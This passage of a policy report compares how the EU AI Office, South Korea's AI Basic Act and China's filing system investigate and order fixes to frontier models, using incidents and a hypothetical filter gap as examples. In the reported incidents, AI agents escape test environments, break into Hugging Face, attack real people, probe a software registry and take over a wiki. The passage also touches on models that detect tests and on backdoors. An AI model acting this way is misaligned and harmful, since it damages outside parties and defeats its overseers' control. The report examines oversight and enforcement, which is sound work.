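Unlike California's categories, these can cover a cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt and the losses are small. California's emergency office concluded that the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold, but OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) argues that the Act required a report in that case but may not in future ones. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July.

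The reporting duty is unclear in another OpenAI incident. Outside researchers found that the company's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and written about 18,000 posts there, mostly to one another. No measurable harm came to light. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* pointed out that such misbehaviour has no obvious reporting deadline, because the deadlines depend on harm or a breach.

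Researchers also reported that OpenAI agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May and tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to collect public information, and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a flaw. The Commission confirmed to the news site Euractiv that OpenAI had filed no incident report (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Euractiv inferred that OpenAI may be interpreting the reporting duty narrowly.

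News reports conflict on whether OpenAI reported the wiki incident. The Next Web, citing Reuters, wrote that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier had confirmed that OpenAI reported it but would not say when. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported it. The Next Web's article appears to be the earlier one, so a late filing would not explain the conflict. Without a public register of incident reports, outsiders cannot check which account is right.

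Regnier warned companies that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and had to be precise about planned remedies. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found no information on any OpenAI framework for reporting serious incidents. OpenAI announced one in September 2026, after the wiki and RubyGems cases became public. Outsiders discovered both cases, and a faster internal process will help only with incidents the company notices.

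### From questions to compulsory testing

The AI Office can start with an informal conversation. Before August 2026 it could do little else, and companies decided whether to give it access to their models. The radio station KFGO reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said that from August requests for information and, where necessary, access to models would "become mandatory" (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

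Article 91 of the Act lets the Commission demand documents and information. It could ask the hypothetical company which versions of the model are in use, what safeguards each one has, and how many customers have the filter switched off. If the company answered truthfully, the AI Office would find the gap without testing the model.

The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate a model in two situations. The Office may check whether a developer is obeying the Act, but only if the information already gathered is not enough. It may also investigate a systemic risk at EU level, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. In both situations it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards before it asks for access.

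#### What access can include

The practical rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). The regulation took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission must specify the technical means, the components and the deadline in a formal decision, and the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation. It may cover:

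- an interface to the model
- the model's weights and source code
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- tools to inspect and change the system's internal state while the model is running
- any level of access that the company gives its own employees

The last item is particularly useful against selective disclosure. An evaluator with only the public interface would see the hypothetical company's filter working, while one with an employee's access could compare the public and business versions. Access to the weights would also help the evaluator look for backdoors, which black-box tests do not reliably detect.

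The company must not impose technical limits that seriously hinder the evaluation, and the Commission can set minimum speeds and capacities. An interface that allows only a few hundred requests a day would therefore probably not satisfy a demand for large-scale testing. The investigators of the Hugging Face breach had to wait for OpenAI to switch off safety filters that blocked their work. The AI Office could make switching off such filters a condition of access.

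The Commission can also require the company to switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as needed to protect the evaluation. A developer that could read the test questions might train its next model to answer them, and would know which risks worried the regulator. But logs are also a safety control. In July, AISI's agents attacked real people during a test, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch it live. If the Commission has the company turn off its logs during a test of hacking ability, the Commission will need to keep its own record of what the model does and have someone watch the test as it runs.

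None of this access shows who approved a release or whether staff objected. Neither Article 92 nor the new regulation mentions unannounced visits or compulsory interviews with employees. The AI Office can demand written records under Article 91, but it would be less likely than Quinn Emanuel was at Cruise to discover that employees remembered the same meeting differently.

#### Who can do the testing

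The Commission may appoint outside experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose them through an open call, from a standing list, through public procurement, or directly from the scientific panel. It must consider whether an expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer, and whether the expert has had a contract with the company under evaluation or any other developer in at least the previous 12 months. Experts must declare their interests, keep what they learn confidential and stay independent throughout. A developer can object to an appointment, but the Commission decides.

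The Commission weighs these factors, and the regulation does not automatically exclude anyone who has worked with a developer. A strict ban would exclude many of the people who know how to do the work. Hjalmar Wijk, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, sits on the scientific panel. The Commission would have to consider that investigation's ties to OpenAI, including the free computing credits, before appointing Wijk to evaluate one of the company's models. It could reasonably decide that Wijk's experience outweighed any loss of independence, but it would need to explain why.

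### Who can warn the AI Office

If the hypothetical company leaves the business exemption out of its model report, the AI Office may have no reason to ask about it. The Act therefore lets other people raise concerns in several ways.

The scientific panel can send a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. An alert gives the AI Office grounds for an evaluation even without an incident. The panel's 60 members come mostly from universities and are appointed for renewable two-year terms. They chose Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Members can learn from published research, for example, that a new kind of attack works on several companies' models. But they will seldom know about an unpublished exemption for a few customers unless somebody tells them or the AI Office shares its documents.

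The alerts were also supposed to fill a gap in enforcement, because the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, a year before the main enforcement powers. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission would rely on the panel to monitor models during that year. However, the Commission did not announce the panel's members until 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026), so the panel had no members for ten of the twelve months.

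Anyone who works with a provider of AI models or systems can report possible violations through the EU's secure whistleblower tool, while California's law protects only employees with certain safety responsibilities. An engineer or a salesperson at the hypothetical company could use the EU tool to report the missing filter. The tool does not by itself protect whistleblowers from retaliation, though, and someone employed in California would need to know whether EU rules cover them.

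Companies that build their own products on a general-purpose model, known as downstream providers, can complain through a separate channel. A security firm that had bought the unfiltered version might notice the problem and report it. If such a complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the case. Individuals and other businesses can complain about AI systems that the AI Office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the developer of its underlying model. None of these channels was designed for the victim of an escaped research model. Hugging Face didn't know which company's agents had attacked it, so it could not initially have filed a complaint against OpenAI.

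### Orders, interim measures and fines

Article 93 lets the Commission tell a developer to comply with its duties, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These measures are formally requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that ignores one, so they serve as corrective orders. The Commission could tell the hypothetical company to restore the filter for every customer, or to stop offering the business version in the EU until it does.

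The company could also offer a remedy itself. After a structured dialogue, the Commission can make the company's commitments legally binding and declare that it sees no need for further action. Christoph notes that EU competition law has a similar procedure. It can produce a remedy without years of argument about guilt, but the quality of the remedy depends on how the commitments are worded. The AI Office could check whether the company kept a promise to leave the filter on for every customer, test it after each update and report the error rate, whereas a promise to "maintain appropriate safeguards" would let the company decide what was appropriate.

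#### Acting before the investigation ends

Regulation 2026/1755 allows the Commission to order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. The Commission must also make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act, meaning that the evidence points to an infringement on first examination. The measures expressly include keeping a model off the market. California's suspension of Cruise's permits worked in a similar way.

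A developer might go to court to challenge the Commission's power to block a model. The regulation is based on two articles of the Act, one about arrangements for evaluations and the other about procedures for fines, and the developer could argue that neither lets the Commission create such a power. The Commission could answer that procedures for serious risks would be of little use if it could not act in time. By early December 2026, the Commission had not publicly used the power on a general-purpose model, so no court had decided the question.

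#### Failing to cooperate and breaking a safety duty

The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph estimates that 3% would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

A developer can become liable for failing to cooperate, by giving the Commission false or incomplete information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It can also become liable for breaking one of the underlying duties, for example by assessing a model's risks badly or protecting the model poorly.

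A failure to cooperate is usually easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard. If the hypothetical company sends the AI Office a list of its model's versions and leaves out the unfiltered one, the Commission can compare the list with the company's own records and doesn't have to show that the missing version was dangerous. To punish the company for a weak safeguard, the Commission would have to establish what an adequate one looked like, and experts may disagree about that.

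Published accounts differ on the maximum fine for failing to cooperate. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for ignoring an information request or refusing access. The Next Web says the higher limit covers both kinds of breach, which matches Article 101 of the Act. If the lower limit applied, a company that expected an evaluation to go badly might find it cheaper to refuse access.

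Before it fines a developer, the Commission must send the developer preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus supporting evidence. The developer can see the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. A limited number of its outside lawyers and experts can usually read the whole file without redactions if they keep it secret. Anthropic had no comparable opportunity when the US Commerce Department restricted Fable 5.

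These protections take time. The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, and an information request or other investigative step restarts that period, up to a normal maximum of ten years, not counting time spent in court. By then the model would be long out of date. Interim measures and Article 93 are the useful powers for an urgent danger, and the fine is mainly a reason to obey them.

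#### Checking the repair

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the developer's measures do not work, if the developer breaks a binding commitment or gave incomplete or misleading information, or if the model's systemic risk changes significantly. The last ground suits a product that changes with every update. But the regulation does not require anyone to test the model again after a repair. Unless the Commission asks for regular results or schedules a second evaluation, it may again need a whistleblower to learn that an update has switched the filter off.

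An order to withdraw a model from the EU market also leaves it available elsewhere. An attacker outside the EU could still use the hypothetical model against a European power station. If the developer had published the weights, people inside the EU could keep using their copies too. Repairing the model would protect more people than withdrawing it, though the developer might repair only its European version.

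### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The Commission was already in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins two days before its new powers began (Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). It first used these powers on 24 August, when it sent formal questions to developers of general-purpose models. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" but was less simple than the title suggests. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties.

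The AI Office then sent both companies formal requests about the break-ins because it judged the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treated the inquiries as a test of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. The Commission wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any organisation based in the EU.

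The scientific panel held a special meeting on 9 October to discuss incidents of lost control, the difficulty of monitoring new models, and AI systems that help build their successors. Virkkunen told the panel that the AI Office's first requests covered outside evaluation, how companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether developers run models in environments that the models cannot break out of.

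On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against both companies and could open them that month. The decision might be delayed until January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

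The AI Office can investigate further without opening formal proceedings, though these would bring the companies closer to a possible fine. It could already demand access to a model under Article 92, and these incidents give it good reason to, because METR and Redwood Research could not run the prototype that had done most of the damage at Hugging Face. The AI Office could also ask for the transcripts that OpenAI left out of the METR and Redwood investigation, including those from May and from after 13 July. The May transcripts would help show whether OpenAI had ignored an early warning sign.

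The duty to manage systemic risks had applied since August 2025, but the agents attacked Hugging Face about three weeks before the Commission gained its power to fine. OpenAI could argue that the Commission cannot punish conduct from before it had that power. The Commission would have a stronger case if it found that poor safeguards had continued into August, when it gained the power, or that a company had given misleading answers to the October requests.

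### Does the research exemption cover internal testing?

The AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, though it does apply to testing in real-world conditions. The break-ins happened during tests, and OpenAI has said that the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was a research prototype never intended for release.

Some lawyers therefore think the incidents fall outside the Act. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori of Vrije Universiteit Brussel calls the Act "product legislation", built around ideas such as placing a product on the market. Gori thinks experts have not yet agreed how far the AI Office can act against an unreleased model. The exemption also has a practical reason, since researchers need to try out unfinished models, and a company that expected a fine whenever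 a dangerous-capability test went wrong might run fewer tests.

The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares that the duty to assess and reduce systemic risks applies "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, so the duty begins months before a release. People familiar with the Commission's preparations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

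The Commission's interpretation makes good sense for a model that a company intends to sell. Much of the danger can arise while the model is in the laboratory with its safeguards off, and the Act requires developers to test their models' weaknesses. It would be strange if a company had to run those tests but had no duty to run them safely. The argument is weaker for a prototype that never reaches the market, because the Act then has no product for the earlier duties to apply to.

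Three facts could still help the Commission. First, GPT-5.6 Sol, which The Next Web describes as OpenAI's flagship, powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. If Sol was already on sale in the EU, OpenAI's duties for it had begun, and the company would have to argue that they did not cover a test of the same model. Second, the agents reached real companies over the open internet, so the Commission could try to invoke the exception for real-world testing. OpenAI would reply that it had meant the test to stay isolated and that the exception concerns planned trials. Third, both companies had other models on the European market. If the same weak controls protected those models, the Commission could base its case on those models and use the break-ins as evidence.

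Even if the Commission won on the exemption, it would still have to decide what to order. It can't withdraw a prototype that was never on the market. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers restricting market access one of the Act's strongest tools, but he points out that a company can say it has shut down one model and moved to another. He suggests that regulators spell out the precautions they could require, such as limits on internet access until a company has solved its safety problems. Such an order would deal directly with what went wrong in July and would also apply to the next prototype.

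Other EU laws may apply whatever a court decides about the exemption. The Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from defective products, but a manufacturer can argue that the product left its control against the manufacturer's will. Gori asks whether an AI company should be able to use that argument without showing what it did to prevent the escape.

### Enough staff for the powers?

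The AI Office had 145 staff at the end of July 2026, a Commission official told Soares. Of these, 38 worked on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more enforcement posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. AISI, which does no enforcement, has more than 100 technical staff.

A report by the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone, according to Christoph. The safety and compliance teams would have 110 people if they received all 38 new posts, 50 fewer than the recommended minimum. The comparison is rough, because the compliance team also works on other parts of the Act and the AI Office has several years to recruit. Some of the new staff will probably have to work on chatbots and other systems, which the AI Office supervises when their provider also developed the underlying model.

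The shortage especially limits the use of Regulation 2026/1755. An evaluator who receives a frontier model's weights needs secure computers to run it on, people who can interpret its internal activity, and months of time. Outside experts could do part of this work, but Christoph notes that few people qualified to assess frontier models are independent of the companies.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, argues that the AI Office should focus its limited staff on the few developers with the most capable models. SaferAI and other organisations have urged the Commission to use its powers early, because the first three to six months could shape enforcement for years. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the legal powers are sufficient but wants the Commission to give the AI Office more money, expertise and political support.

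Political support may be the hardest of these to maintain, because most of the leading developers are American. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". The Commission has also used new powers gradually in the past. Christoph recalls that it opened proceedings against several large platforms soon after the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content, began to apply to them in August 2023. None of those early cases led to a fine in the first year.

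## South Korea: safety results filed with a ministry that can order corrections

South Korea has separate bodies for testing models and ordering changes to them, while the European AI Office can do both. Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must send the results of their safety work to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can investigate the developers and issue corrective orders. The Korean AI Safety Institute is responsible for evaluating AI but cannot give orders.

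### Which models carry the safety duty

The lawyer Andrew Eichen explains in *A Window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* that the Act has three groups of duties, covering transparency, the safety of frontier models, and "high-impact" AI. High-impact AI means systems used in areas such as energy supply, health care, hiring and lending, regardless of how much computing power went into them. The Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* notes that one system can fall under both the frontier and the high-impact rules.

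The frontier duty is in Article 32. It applies only if an AI system meets three conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art AI technology.
- It risks a broad and serious effect on people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights.

The first condition matches California's threshold and is ten times the European one. California uses computing power alone to define frontier models, whereas South Korea's ministry must also consider the technology and the risk. The draft decree left the minister to set these further criteria by public notice, according to Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act*. The ministry therefore has considerable influence over how many companies the duty covers.

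When the Act took effect in January, the government believed that no existing model, Korean or foreign, met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. There is no public sign that it has named one since. That view is now harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic already come under California's law, so computing power alone probably does not exclude their newest models. By September, the Korean press reported that some people considered OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the first artificial general intelligence (박, 2026, in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). It would be hard to argue that such a model does not use state-of-the-art technology.

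The ministry could still say that a model posed no broad and serious risk. But whether a company has to assess its model's risks depends partly on those risks, so a developer that has not looked hard for them could sincerely believe that it has nothing to submit.

### What the operator must do and submit

A company covered by Article 32 must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the minister. The ministry published guidelines on the day the Act took effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Science and ICT released artificial intelligence safety assurance guidelines* describes them as covering who is responsible, how to deal with reasonably foreseeable risks, and continuous monitoring.

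The guidelines are not binding, but the ministry has been drafting a notice that would be. An early version was part of its original package of rules, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The ministry released a later draft for comment in the summer of 2026. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, described and criticised that draft in *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서* (2026).

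The draft would require three reports after a safety incident:

1. Within 24 hours of learning of the incident, the company tells the ministry that it has happened.
2. Within seven days of that first report, it describes its initial response.
3. Within 15 days of the first report, it explains the cause, the scale of the damage, what it has done to remove any remaining risk and how it will prevent a repeat.

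The third report would give officials a list of promised repairs to check, which California's "short and plain statement" does not.

BSA thinks 15 days is too short to find the cause of a complicated incident, and the Hugging Face breach supports this. Under the Korean draft, OpenAI's final report would have been due around 5 August, counting from the day the company linked its agents to the attack. Outside investigators corrected the company's first explanation of why the agents attacked three weeks after that deadline. BSA wants companies to submit the final report as soon as practicable, with no fixed date, but a company could then take months. The ministry could instead keep the deadline and require corrections as new facts emerge, much as American crash-reporting rules do.

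The definition of an incident is also broad. It covers an AI failure that causes serious harm to public safety, or that turns a risk to life, physical safety or fundamental rights into reality. BSA points out that fundamental rights under the Korean constitution include privacy and property, so companies may struggle to tell a reportable incident from an ordinary wrong answer. They might report too much, or assess fewer risks to have less to report, a danger Arnold and Llerena also saw in American rules. BSA prefers a definition limited to death, serious injury or major property damage, with no duty to report until the company has confirmed an incident. This would be clearer but would exclude most early warning signs, including those OpenAI staff noticed in May.

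BSA, a trade association to which OpenAI belongs, asked for a delay in comments it sent on 24 August. Three days earlier, OpenAI had publicly asked California to make monitoring compulsory during training and testing. A trade association's position is not necessarily that of every member.

One of BSA's objections concerns companies that adapt other developers' models. The draft counts fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) towards the total. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ calculations and a customer adds another 10²⁵. If the model also met the other two conditions, the customer would take on the whole safety duty, including risks from the original training that it knows little about, while the original developer might have no duty. BSA reasonably suggests limiting the customer's duty to the risks its own changes create. But nobody would then be responsible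 for the original training unless the rules also required the first developer to hand over its test results.

### How an investigation leads to an order

Under Article 40, the ministry can start a "fact-finding investigation" when it discovers or suspects a violation, or when somebody reports one. Asia Economy's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* gives examples of possible complaints, such as AI-generated content without a watermark or a failure to disclose risks properly. A business customer that noticed the hypothetical company's missing filter could therefore report it without proving that anyone had been hurt.

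Officials can then demand documents and data and inspect the company's premises. If they find a violation, the minister can order the company to stop or correct it. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), this includes the power to suspend a service that threatens safety. Unlike the European regulation, Article 40 does not explicitly provide for access to a model's weights or to a version without safeguards, so a developer could dispute a demand for either. For example, it might hand over every document about a model's filter but refuse to let officials test the model with the filter off.

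The investigation power was controversial from the start. Asia Economy reported that the ministry added it to the bill at a parliamentary subcommittee meeting and that the clause went through in a single day. The government later said the decree would allow exceptions, but companies complained that the government had not given clear criteria for them.

The ministry plans to investigate only in extremely exceptional cases that cause serious social problems, such as deaths or human rights violations, according to Digital Today. The law lets officials act on suspicion, but they lose much of that advantage if they wait for serious harm. For example, an employee's report that an agent had reached the internet without permission might justify an investigation under Article 40, but probably wouldn't lead to one.

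A company that ignores a corrective order can be fined up to 30 million won, or about $21,000. Cooley also lists fines for refusing an inspection, failing to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and failing to appoint a representative in South Korea. It lists no fine for poor safety work or failure to submit results. The ministry can fine a company for those only if it disobeys a corrective order, so a company could wait for an order before doing the work.

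The ministry has also promised not to impose fines for at least a year. AlgeriaTech reports that this delay ends on 22 January 2027 and applies only to fines, so officials can already inspect companies and order them to suspend a service. A company that disobeyed an order in 2026 would be breaking the law but would not be fined.

The Act's amendments took effect in January and July 2026, but neither the maximum fine nor the grace period appears to have changed. Shin & Kim's *AI 산업 육성 강화를 위한 AI기본법 시행령 개정안 입법예고* (2026) describes measures to reorganise the national AI strategy council, support specialists and encourage public bodies to use AI. In August, BSA still gave the computing threshold as 10²⁶.

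A foreign developer may have to appoint a local representative, who answers the government's questions and is responsible for safety reports. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, lists three tests, any one of which is enough:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
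- an average of at least a million daily users in South Korea over three months

A foreign company that the ministry has fined for ignoring an order may also need a representative in South Korea. This gives officials someone in the country to deal with, but the evidence they need may still be on servers abroad.

By early December 2026 there were no known reports of an investigation or corrective order under the Act. This is weak evidence about how willing the ministry would be to use its powers, because the grace period was still running and apparently no model was subject to the safety duty.

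### The institute's place outside the chain of orders

Article 12 of the AI Basic Act provides for the Korean AI Safety Institute, which gives the institute a firmer legal basis than its American counterpart, CAISI. After visiting the institute in October, 정 (2026), in *[AI 세이프가드] ③ AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다……한국의 'AI 안전 시험장' 가보니*, reported that it is building a national system for evaluating AI safety. The institute also advises companies, and in July it published a Korean guide to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (*EU 인공지능법 범용인공지능(GPAI) 실천강령(CoP) 한글 안내서 발간*, 2026).

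The minister holds the powers to investigate and give orders. No public rule appears to require the ministry to send companies' safety results to the institute, or to respond if the institute finds a problem. The institute could presumably report a suspected violation as anyone else can, and officials could ask for its help. Both would depend on good relations between the two bodies.

Suppose the institute tests the hypothetical company's business version and finds that it helps with attacks on power stations. The ministry would still have to identify a violation. If the model falls outside Article 32, the company has no frontier safety duty to break. The high-impact rules might not apply either, because they cover AI used in supplying energy, and this model is a general-purpose product that somebody could use to attack the supplier. If Article 32 does apply, the company has to reduce its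 model's risks, but the Act sets no limit on how often a filter may fail, so officials would need a standard for deciding that the company had done too little.

The split could also let a company pass with a risk assessment that looks thorough but rests on weak tests. Ministry lawyers can check whether every section is there, but it takes a specialist to notice that the testers used too little computing power or that the model probably knew it was in a test.

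One reason to kethe institute separate from the ministry is that, as in Britain, companies may tell it more if it does not decide their punishment. The ministry could preserve that separation and still give the institute a way to raise urgent findings. It could send every set of safety results to the institute for review and promise a written answer within a fixed time whenever the institute warns of serious danger. The EU's scientific panel already has a similar way to alert the AI Office.

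### The argument over a light start

The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, argued in September that a country trying to catch up in AI should not slow itself down as a leading country might. He wanted bold investment in research and industry, along with effective controls. In October 2025 he told parliament that start-ups felt heavy pressure from the prospect of investigations, and that the ministry was considering a grace period for investigations too, according to Asia Economy. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, argued that broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers" could misdirect oversight and hold back innovation.

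Lenient enforcement at first makes sense for small companies still learning which rules apply to them. The case for leniency is weaker under Article 32, because few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁶ calculations. The companies likely to reach that threshold are among the richest in the industry, and several already prepare similar documents for California and the EU.

The $21,000 fine is tiny for these companies. It would be 0.003% of a year's revenue for a foreign company with just enough total revenue to need a local representative. California's maximum is almost 50 times as high, and the EU's is a percentage of worldwide turnover. The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min made the critics' case in the title of an opinion piece, *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*. In most cases, the order probably matters more than the fine, since a large company would be reluctant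 to defy a government publicly in a country where it has customers. This is less certain when obeying would mean withdrawing a profitable model, because the fine gives the company almost no additional reason to obey.

Money also limits what the government can check. The ministry plans to spend less than 30 billion won (about $20 million) on AI safety and trust in 2027, against more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure, according to figures that the lawmaker Lee Ju-hee obtained (박, 2026, in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*). Some gap is reasonable because computing infrastructure is expensive. But the safety budget is also smaller than the £60 million a year that Britain plans to give AISI alone, and it has to cover more than South Korea's institute.

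Others object to the law's design. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, said in November that companies still could not tell who had which duties, and that the law lacked adequate procedures for assigning responsibility and compensating victims when an AI system acting on its own causes an accident (김, 2026, in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*). In *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, Park (2026) argues that the ministry used its rules to change the Act's underlying logic without asking parliament to amend it. This narrowed the law but confused the responsibilities of developers and the businesses that use their models.

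The rules may change before anyone has tested them on a frontier model. The presidential council on AI strategy has called for amendments, and in March 2026 the ministry set up a study group to review the Act. BSA, a member of the group, expects it to consider whether computing power is still the right threshold and which companies should have the safety duty. BSA has asked the ministry to delay the binding notice until the group finishes. Until then, companies would have only non-binding guidance on how to meet the duty.

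## China: self-assessment, official testing and approval before release

A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public needs a filing number from the government. To get one, it assesses its own service, submits the results and lets officials test the product. In Britain and the United States, by contrast, government testers normally get access to an unreleased model only if its developer agrees.

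Seven government bodies issued the rules in July 2023 as interim measures on generative AI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, runs the filing system. The measures' Chinese text covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and exempts organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public. Services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" need a security assessment and an algorithm filing (Library of Congress, 2023). In practice, this phrase covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators, according to *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a Bit Wise article based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in the spring of 2024.

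### How a service gets its number

The city of Guangzhou has published a guide to filing that sets out the process:

1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and receives a filing form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and sets up test accounts.
3. It submits everything to the provincial office.
4. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the service. If either falls short, the company revises its documents or adjusts the model and tries again.
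5. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and makes its own technical assessment. If the service passes, it gets a number. If not, the company has to file again.

The documents include the safety assessment, the list of keywords the service blocks and the questions the company used in its tests. The company must also provide test accounts both with and without its extra moderation, so officials can see how the model behaves without it. For the hypothetical company, this would show what business customers without the moderation could get from the model, although officials would still have to ask about power stations.

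A company that builds an app on somebody else's filed model usually only has to register the app with the local office, without submitting a safety assessment. The lawyers 朱 and 吕 (2026) point out in *企业AI备案了吗* that substantial retraining may turn the app into a new service that needs a full filing. The public rules do not define how much retraining counts as substantial.

The number of filed generative AI services in China has grown quickly, from 302 at the end of 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*) to 748 a year later (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By 31 October 2026 there were 1,245, along with 955 registered apps and functions, according to the latest notice from the Cyberspace Administration of China (*关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

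Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who wrote that many companies merely had to register their assessments, and Matt Sheehan, who wrote that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model's safety. The interviews mostly support Sheehan, since lawyers described several rounds of official testing, with the company retraining its model between rounds. The Guangzhou guide also requires a model to pass a test before approval, so "licence" seems the better description for a public chatbot.

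### Who does the testing

The company does the first assessment itself. Lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced some of the official tests, though they didn't know to whom. They disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or just forwarded documents, and practice may have differed between provinces.

Shanghai's arrangements are better documented. One tender, *互联网新技术新应用安全评估专项*, sought a contractor to carry out at least 28 security assessments and six rounds of monitoring by 20 November 2026, with a team of at least ten people. The government, not the company being assessed, pays the contractor, which avoids the usual conflict of interest in private audits. But the contractor also helps the city's cyberspace office advise companies on their filing documents. The tender includes confidentiality rules but does not bar the contractor from testing a service whose filing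 it helped prepare.

Local governments also have an interest in their companies' success. The office for promoting industry in Shanghai's Xuhui District offered up to 1.25 million yuan for a contract to coach local model developers on filings and run routine safety tests for them. These tests are a service to companies and do not replace the official review, but they could help a developer find faults before officials do.

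### What the national standard requires

GB/T 45654-2025 took effect on 1 November 2025. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated it as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). "GB/T" marks a recommended standard, but this one is meant to support filing, registration and testing, so a company that ignored it would probably have trouble getting a filing or registration number. The drafting organisations included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud, so some companies tested against the standard also helped write it.

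The standard lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The company builds three question banks and updates them at least once a month.

| What the test measures | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Passing result |
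|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers avoid all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human reviewers and 1,000 for software | At least 90% acceptable in each check |
| Whether the model refuses questions it should refuse | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Whether the model answers questions it should answer | 500 questions | 300 | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 90% pass rate is in the main text of the standard. The bank sizes, sample sizes and limits on refusals are in an appendix of reference methods, so testers have more freedom to depart from them.

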